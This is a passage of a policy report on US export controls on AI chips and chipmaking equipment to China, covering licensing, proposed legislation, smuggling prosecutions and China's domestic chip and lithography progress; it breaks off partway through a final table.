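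According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese customs officers were told not to admit the H200. Later that month, the press reported that some large companies had received conditional permission to import it. Beijing seems to want imports to fill a shortage without Chinese AI companies depending on them in the long term. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance in technology and restricts foreign firms as domestic ones improve.

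### What BIS approved and what Nvidia shipped

BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Exporters had asked to ship 3.4 million, nearly four times as many. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military.

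The committee's records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Shepardson and Freifeld likewise reported that Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, and that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that "very few" had gone to China.

Deliveries then rose. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the chips approved by May.

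On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)). Washington had not withdrawn its approval. Nvidia can easily afford to stop, because the Chinese sales were about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter. These figures cover only legal sales, and smugglers have also brought in chips that BIS would never have licensed.

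### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Many members of Congress want their own power to restrict chip sales, because a president can loosen BIS's rules without their approval. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act after Trump's announcement about the H200. The bill would give Congress advance notice of chip sales and a chance to try to block them, as it already has with large arms sales. Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

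Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the House defence bill, is a detailed version. It divides data-centre accelerators into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence for the more powerful class, "restricted" chips, which have either a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds the first limit. If Nvidia sold just one of the B200's two dies, the TPP would fall to about 18,000, but the density would be about 22.5 on a die of about 800 square millimetres, so it would still be restricted. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at the much lower limits of October 2023.

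For other controlled accelerators, such as the H200, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days in advance, naming the buyer and the quantity. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not help the Chinese military or reduce the supply of chips and HBM for Americans. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to stop the sale, but the president could veto it, so Congress would usually need two thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that the president supported. The notices could still deter some sales, because they would give members of Congress details that BIS normally keeps confidential.

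Mast's text would also have cancelled all existing licences for these chips. BIS would then have had to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Since the text set no deadline for the strategy, the administration could have prolonged this temporary ban indefinitely.

The defence bill of 8 December 2026 includes a version of the act. Shepardson and Freifeld quoted the former official Chris McGuire as saying that it would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

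BIS already usually refuses Blackwell licences, so the ban would mainly limit the president. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a slowed-down Blackwell chip. If the bill becomes law at the end of 2026, he could not allow one until mid-2028, when the first Blackwell accelerators will be more than three years old.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia had already helped to keep a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous defence bill. By December its position had apparently changed. At a Senate hearing, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind both measures in the Senate, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting him and that Huang was now "for it", Faisal reported.

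### Dependence or scarce compute?

Supporters argue that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. Huang gave senators this reason for letting China have access to earlier generations of chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick said more bluntly in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Kessler as saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also stresses that the chips are generations behind the best (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains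 steam* (2026)).

Mast, Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argue that the sales give a rival the resource it lacks most. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that American chips could greatly strengthen its AI industry and its military (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, objected that Trump had made the controls negotiable in trade talks.

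The case for selling depends largely on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. An H200 gives China more compute without taking business from Huawei if Huawei can already sell every accelerator it makes. If Huawei has chips left over, the H200 reduces the income that would fund its next generation. The requests to ship 3.4 million chips suggest that China was short of compute in early 2026, which supports the case against sales. Beijing's efforts to discourage purchases support the case for sales, since officials would have little reason to turn away useful chips unless they thought imports would hurt domestic suppliers.

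The dependence argument has two further weaknesses. Buyers become dependent on a supplier when they expect to keep it, and Washington has twice banned chips that Nvidia designed for China, in October 2023 and April 2025. A sensible Chinese company would buy American chips when it could but still prepare its software for Chinese ones. Coding agents also make that preparation cheaper, as they have for companies moving from Nvidia to AMD.

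The opponents' case is weaker where the chips would otherwise go unused, but that is hard to imagine while accelerators are scarce. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM. If the 879,000 chips BIS approved were all H200s, they would need about 5.3 million stacks, nearly half of what AMD needs for its 2027 plans. BIS makes exporters promise not to delay orders from their own American customers, but Nvidia could keep that promise and still fill Chinese orders with memory that AMD needed for American ones.

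## How are the controls evaded, and how are they enforced?

AI chips reach China illegally mainly through companies in other countries that claim to be the final buyers. Chipmaking machines are harder to smuggle, so Chinese fabs stockpile them before a ban takes effect or buy them through companies that no ban covers, which is often legal. BIS has a few hundred staff and depends heavily on sellers to notice suspicious orders.

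### Resale and front companies

A server with eight Nvidia accelerators fits in a crate and can sell for several hundred thousand dollars. In the simplest scheme, a company in Southeast Asia says it is ordering servers for its own data centre, then ships them to China. The order looks legal to the manufacturer, and the resale happens where American officials have little presence.

Front companies are cheap to set up, and new ones can replace any that BIS puts on the Entity List. The suspended affiliates rule would cover subsidiaries of listed companies, but not a front company that hides its owner. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases.

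The chain can also start inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies there had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of those deals may be legal, since Chinese companies can often rent computing power abroad.

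### The prosecutions

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Steven Chang and a contractor, Willy Sun. They allege that Liaw and Chang used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to order the servers (eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*). The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to Converge Digest. Prosecutors also allege that the group filled a warehouse with dummy servers to deceive auditors.

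In October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, as the company stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

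| Case | Value of goods | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | About $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty |
| Servers sent through Singapore and Malaysia | About $390 million | Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 |
| Owner of a California technology company | Over $300 million | Arrest |
| Hao Global, a Texas company | At least $160 million | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 |

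The California figure comes from Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In another case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over an attempt to send servers, probably also Supermicro's, to China (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Most of these cases reached court a year or more after the first shipments, and although convictions can deter other smugglers, they don't recover the chips.

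### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres and was a large Nvidia customer. Its former executive Alice Huang is at the centre of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They charged Sam Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with paying for servers and helping to arrange their shipment to China. According to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026), they allege that Shao worked on Megaspeed's behalf and owns another company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. They also allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and send them to Megaspeed. At eight accelerators per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips, some of them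 Blackwells. Prosecutors are investigating Alice Huang but have not charged her. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives his account of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

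Huang disputes that Nvidia broke the law. He said the company follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. He has also denied sharing sensitive information. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about smuggling to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

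The legal question is largely what Nvidia knew and when, because an exporter who ships goods knowing that the buyer will divert them breaks the law even if the paperwork is in order. Letters from the Commerce Department could help to settle this, and a Republican senator has demanded any that warned Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*).

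### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the published estimates measure different things. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers worked largely from reports of individual deals and had to judge how many deals went unreported.

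The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. Chinese dealers were charging about $60,000 for each Blackwell chip sold as part of a server. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same pace. The reporters could count only the deals they found, so this estimate is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

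The Supermicro case allows a rough check of the think tank's range. If each accelerator cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain about 62,000 accelerators, and the $510 million worth that prosecutors say went to China in less than a month of 2025 would contain about 13,000. If the allegations are right, one group moved more chips in that time than the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024. The low end of the range therefore looks implausible, at least for 2025, but the case does little to test the high end.

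### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 a foreign direct product rule has barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered matching dies from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

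The quantities were far larger than in any smuggling case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million such dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so two to three million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million accelerators if every die worked and Huawei could get enough HBM. According to press reports in April 2025, TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

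A foundry can examine the design it is making, but it cannot easily tell who will use the chip. In January 2025, BIS responded by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled accelerator. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Even if a front company lies about its customers, the packaging company can estimate the number of transistors from the die's size and the process used to make it.

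### Machines: stockpiles, neighbouring fabs and legal sales

Governments usually announce controls on machines months before they take effect, and buyers use the time to stock up. After the Dutch government announced its 2023 controls, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose to 46% in the third quarter of that year and reached 49% in early 2024. Chinese companies also stockpiled HBM before the American ban of December 2024. These purchases were legal, but in some cases they delayed the effect of the controls by years.

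Because American rules on end use are stricter for advanced fabs, a company can order a machine for its older fab and use it for advanced work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that a bridge for moving wafers connected two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of which the United States treated as an advanced fab. Wafers from the advanced fab could cross to machines in the other building, so the machines could stay at their permitted address. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

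Legal sales have supplied far more machines than evasion has. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the five largest toolmakers. It found that they sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of their combined sales. The company figures below are approximate because the companies' financial years differ.

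| Company | Sales to China | China's share of its sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11 billion | 36% |
| Applied Materials | $10 billion | 37% |
| Tokyo Electron | $6 billion to $7 billion | 42% to 44% |
| Lam Research | $6 billion | 42% |
| KLA | $4 billion | 41% to 43% |

The committee objected to the gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese rules and called for wider bans, but it did not accuse the companies of breaking the law with these sales. Its figures do not show how much of the equipment went into advanced production. Many Chinese fabs make only older chips, and an etching machine in one of those fabs adds nothing to China's AI compute unless somebody diverts the machine or its output.

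### Penalties on suppliers

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC without a licence in 2021 and 2022. The company had shipped the machines from Massachusetts to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary sent them on to China. BIS imposed the maximum fine, which was twice the goods' value of about $126 million.

Even a fine of twice the sale's value may not deter a company that thinks only of profit. If the company earns 30% on a sale, the sale is profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 15% (0.3 / 2). Large toolmakers have stronger reasons to comply because they also risk criminal charges and the loss of export rights, but a front company with no assets has far less to lose.

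Other suppliers have paid smaller penalties. The design software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 in 2024 for shipping $17 million of wafers to a company connected with SMIC. It had reported the shipments itself, and BIS reduces penalties to encourage self-reporting.

### BIS and its Dutch counterparts

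BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Nvidia earned that much revenue every four and a half hours in the quarter that ended in October 2026. BIS also controls much more than chips, including aircraft parts, chemicals and encryption. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region that most known smuggling routes pass through.

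BIS can visit a foreign buyer to check that the goods are where they should be, but in China it needs the cooperation of the Chinese Commerce Ministry. If the ministry delays, BIS can restrict the buyer. The restriction hurts an honest company that needs more American goods, but hardly affects one that already has what it wanted.

In the Netherlands, customs checks shipments and exporters' records, and financial crime investigators and prosecutors handle serious cases. Deliberately breaking the export rules can carry up to six years in prison. ASML's scanners are few and easy to trace as they leave the country, so the controls are weakest over what happens later to the machines, their spare parts and their manuals. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing technical files to Russia, which is easier to do unnoticed than exporting a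 scanner.

BIS has also begun to tighten its rules on chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on chip sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing power, and licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The new rules will also give BIS more applications to review.

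### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify that their AI chips have not ended up in China or another embargoed country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*), and the defence bill of 8 December includes a version. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who wrote the act, offered a detailed text in June as Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose among several methods and vary them by region:

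- periodic inspections of the buyer's site
- statements by a trusted company, usually an American one that runs the chips itself, that all of them are accounted for
- electronic location checks, or "pings"

For a ping, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

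maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of at most 100 km. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even over a radio link, which is faster than fibre, it would take about 13.

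A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is not in China. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also delay it. The method requires servers close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so an answer that reached a server there in 2 milliseconds could have come from Vietnam or China.

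Location checks have other limits. If somebody extracts a chip's secret key, a small device near the server could answer in the chip's place. A Chinese company may also be using a chip in a permitted country over the internet. A smuggler can keep a chip offline, and although the missed checks would be a warning, many legitimate data centres will miss checks too. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 1% of them missed a monthly check, somebody would have to explain 10,000 failures a month. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need only about ten more employees under the act, so exporters would have to resolve most of the failures themselves.

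The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing from them. Nvidia had already announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, including their location, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to sustain.

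The industry's concern about trust is more serious. Software that reports a chip's location to an American company could have security flaws, and foreign buyers may suspect that it does more than it should, as Chinese officials did with the H20. Huizenga tried to address this concern in his text, which states that the act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, any mechanism that would hinder the chip's performance, or any physical change to the hardware. With these limits, the checks could reveal a smuggled chip but not stop it from working.

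Supporters reply that verification could make the controls less burdensome for honest buyers. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), suggested that verification could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

Critics also think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location checks are only one option and that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Supermicro case supports the point about inspections, since people who expect an audit have time to set up dummy servers. The deadlines are also long. If a law with the June wording took effect at the end of 2026, the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027 to require any checks, and the checks would apply only to chips that were exported or changed hands after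 that.

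## How far has Chinese chipmaking got, and did the controls speed it up?

By December 2026 Chinese companies were making advanced phone processors without EUV, accelerators about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, and most types of chipmaking machine except modern scanners. The controls have probably helped Chinese toolmakers, because fabs that once preferred American machines now have a reason to try local ones. But the Chinese government had supported these companies for years before 2022, and they were already gaining ground.

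### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry. Its most advanced process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC made on N+3 using only DUV scanners. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the 3 nm process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

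SMIC gets these densities from immersion scanners by multi-patterning, as TSMC did for its first 7 nm chips in 2018. By July 2022, three months before the main American controls, SMIC was selling a simple 7 nm chip for mining cryptocurrency.

Multi-patterning greatly reduces SMIC's output. An NXT:1980i exposes about 275 wafers an hour, so if a layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes that layer on fewer than 70 wafers an hour. An ordinary EUV machine can pattern the same layer in one exposure, on up to 230 wafers an hour. Press reports in early 2024 said that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's.

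Chinese yields were still well below TSMC's in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes. At eight months, a line that starts 10,000 wafers a month has 80,000 in progress at any time, and engineers wait much longer than at TSMC to see whether a change has improved the finished chips.

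TechInsights expected N+3 yields to be too low for data-centre chips, which are much larger than phone processors. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using smaller dies. Its 910C accelerator has two logic dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 4. SMIC does not publish its defect density, but at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield model gives a yield of 14% for the larger die and 30% for the smaller one. Including defective dies, each working pair would use about 98 square centimetres of silicon in the 910C and 27 in the 950.

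SMIC's total capacity is large, but most of it is for older chips. The company could make 1.117 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, and 97.3% of that capacity was in use, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news site's analysis of its accounts. SMIC counts in 200 mm wafers, so that equals about 496,000 a month of the 300 mm wafers that advanced fabs use. SMIC earned an average of $1,008 per 200 mm wafer, or about $2,300 per 300 mm wafer, which is roughly a quarter of what TSMC earns.

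SMIC does not say how much of this capacity is for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12% of its total capacity.

### Huawei's accelerators and the shortage of HBM

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100. It comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits reading the prompt, while the 950DT has HBM and is better at writing the answer. The 950PR could read a 70 GB model from memory about 23 times a second and the 950DT about 57 times, the same as Nvidia's H20.

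Huawei does not publish its output. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026:

| Model | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips would have the peak speed of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the mix of models is much less certain. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI gives a lower figure because it assumes Huawei can make only as many as its remaining foreign HBM allows.

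Memory supply limits Huawei's chip output more than SMIC's capacity does. Each Ascend 950 uses 27 square centimetres of silicon, so making 1.5 million a year would take about 57,000 wafers, or fewer than 5,000 a month. Even if the chips used three times as much silicon, they would take only a quarter of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main Chinese supplier of HBM, and a smaller company, XMC, also makes some. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so much of the 2026 increase won't reach Huawei until 2027. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best.

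Chinese companies covered the shortage from a stockpile of more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. About a third of this year's Ascend chips depend on foreign HBM, so Huawei will need CXMT's expansion just to maintain its output.

Huawei has announced the Ascend 960 and 970 but has not yet released either. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the 960 will go on sale in 2027. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser than N+3, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or from joining more of them in each package. Even if Huawei meets its targets, the 970 would only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

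Software problems reduce the performance customers get from Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia's chips after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and plans systems of 8,192 chips. It has not published the figures needed to judge how well the linked chips share data.

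### Chinese chipmaking machines

China's toolmakers, the largest of which are Naura and AMEC, are strongest in cleaning, etching and deposition. According to press reports in December 2025, China could supply about half of the cleaning and resist-stripping machines it needed, and Naura was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) found that Chinese gains in equipment for older chips were already reducing the revenue of Western and Japanese suppliers.

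Lithography is much further behind. SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) has worked on scanners since 2002. Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has taken over teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. A separate state project is developing EUV.

| Machine | What it has done so far | Plan or claim |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's own scanners | Negligible sales of a 90 nm model | Volume production, with over 90% of key parts from China |
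| Aishengna's immersion scanner | Early testing | About 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 |
| EUV prototype | Produces EUV light, but no working chips | Working chips by 2028 |

SMEE claimed 90% local sourcing of parts in November, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Using mostly Chinese parts makes a scanner's production harder to block with export controls, but does not mean the scanner prints well.

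Reports also conflict on how far Aishengna has got. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported on 28 July that the machine needed more testing and that deliveries were expected later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Either way, fabs don't yet know whether the machines work. The number of machines Aishengna plans for 2027 is about 15% of the 131 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2025.

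Reuters revealed the EUV prototype in December 2025. Former ASML engineers had helped build it in Shenzhen, using parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese media had made bolder claims earlier that year, including that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source confirmed them.

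Forecasts of when Chinese lithography machines will reach commercial use vary widely. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* bases its dates on ASML's history. By its estimate, the prototype Yuliangsheng was testing in 2025 roughly matched ASML's machines of 2007. ASML then needed 8 years to sell a scanner good enough for 7 nm, and TSMC needed 3 more to use such scanners in volume. At the same pace, China would have its own DUV scanners in commercial use between 2033 and 2036, and the same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

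The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about immersion. It expects volume manufacturing in two to five years, but no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The two immersion forecasts may differ less than they seem to, because a scanner can be useful for 28 nm chips years before it is accurate enough for 7 nm.

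ASML's history is only one case, and Chinese companies could progress faster or slower than ASML did. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take apart ASML's machines and can hire people who built them. They can also use AI systems to help with software and simulation. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already among the best in their fields, while Chinese suppliers have less experience. Chinese companies also make less than 1% of the photoresist even for DUV, so a Chinese scanner could still depend on Japanese chemicals.

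### ASML's argument against stricter controls

*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Roger Dassen repeated ASML's warning about the MATCH Act in October 2026. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has also argued that stricter controls would speed up Chinese substitutes. This argument assumes that Chinese fabs will switch to local machines when they lose access to foreign ones, that those machines will work well enough, and that this would not have happened as quickly without stricter controls.

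Chinese fabs seem to switch to domestic equipment when they have to. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic scanner in its fab, but by 2025 SMIC was testing one. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs like SMIC preferred American equipment and gave Chinese suppliers little chance until the controls left them no choice.

Chinese chipmakers still buy from ASML when they can. *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reported that ASML's Chinese sales more than doubled in one quarter of 2026. This supports ASML's argument, because continued sales take customers away from Chinese rivals. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling) quotes Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre, as saying the controls had "successfully created a business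 case for Chinese lithography".

How well Chinese replacements work depends on the machine. Etchers and cleaning tools have succeeded because a fab can try one on a single step and keep foreign machines for the rest, whereas a poor scanner affects every layer it prints. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that making a few immersion scanners is very different from making ones that fabs can rely on for thousands of wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls between the two. CXMT can make it, but two years after the American ban the company can supply enough for only about one in six of Huawei's accelerators.

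### Would it have happened anyway?

China was trying to replace foreign chip technology long before 2022. SMEE began in 2002 as part of the 863 Program, a state research plan. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target for China to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan.

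These plans fell far short of their targets. According to the research firm IC Insights, fabs in China made only 16.7% of the chips sold there in 2021, and Chinese-owned companies made less than half of those. China had money and ambition, but its fabs had little reason to accept domestic machines that were worse than imported ones. Official support has grown since the controls began. The third Big Fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), more than the first two combined.

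If the controls had sharply accelerated the switch, Chinese toolmakers should have gained market share faster after 2022. The table compares the revenue of Naura and AMEC, from their annual accounts, with SEMI's figures for all equipment sales in China. It slightly overstates their share because Naura also sells other products, such as equipment for making solar cells.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
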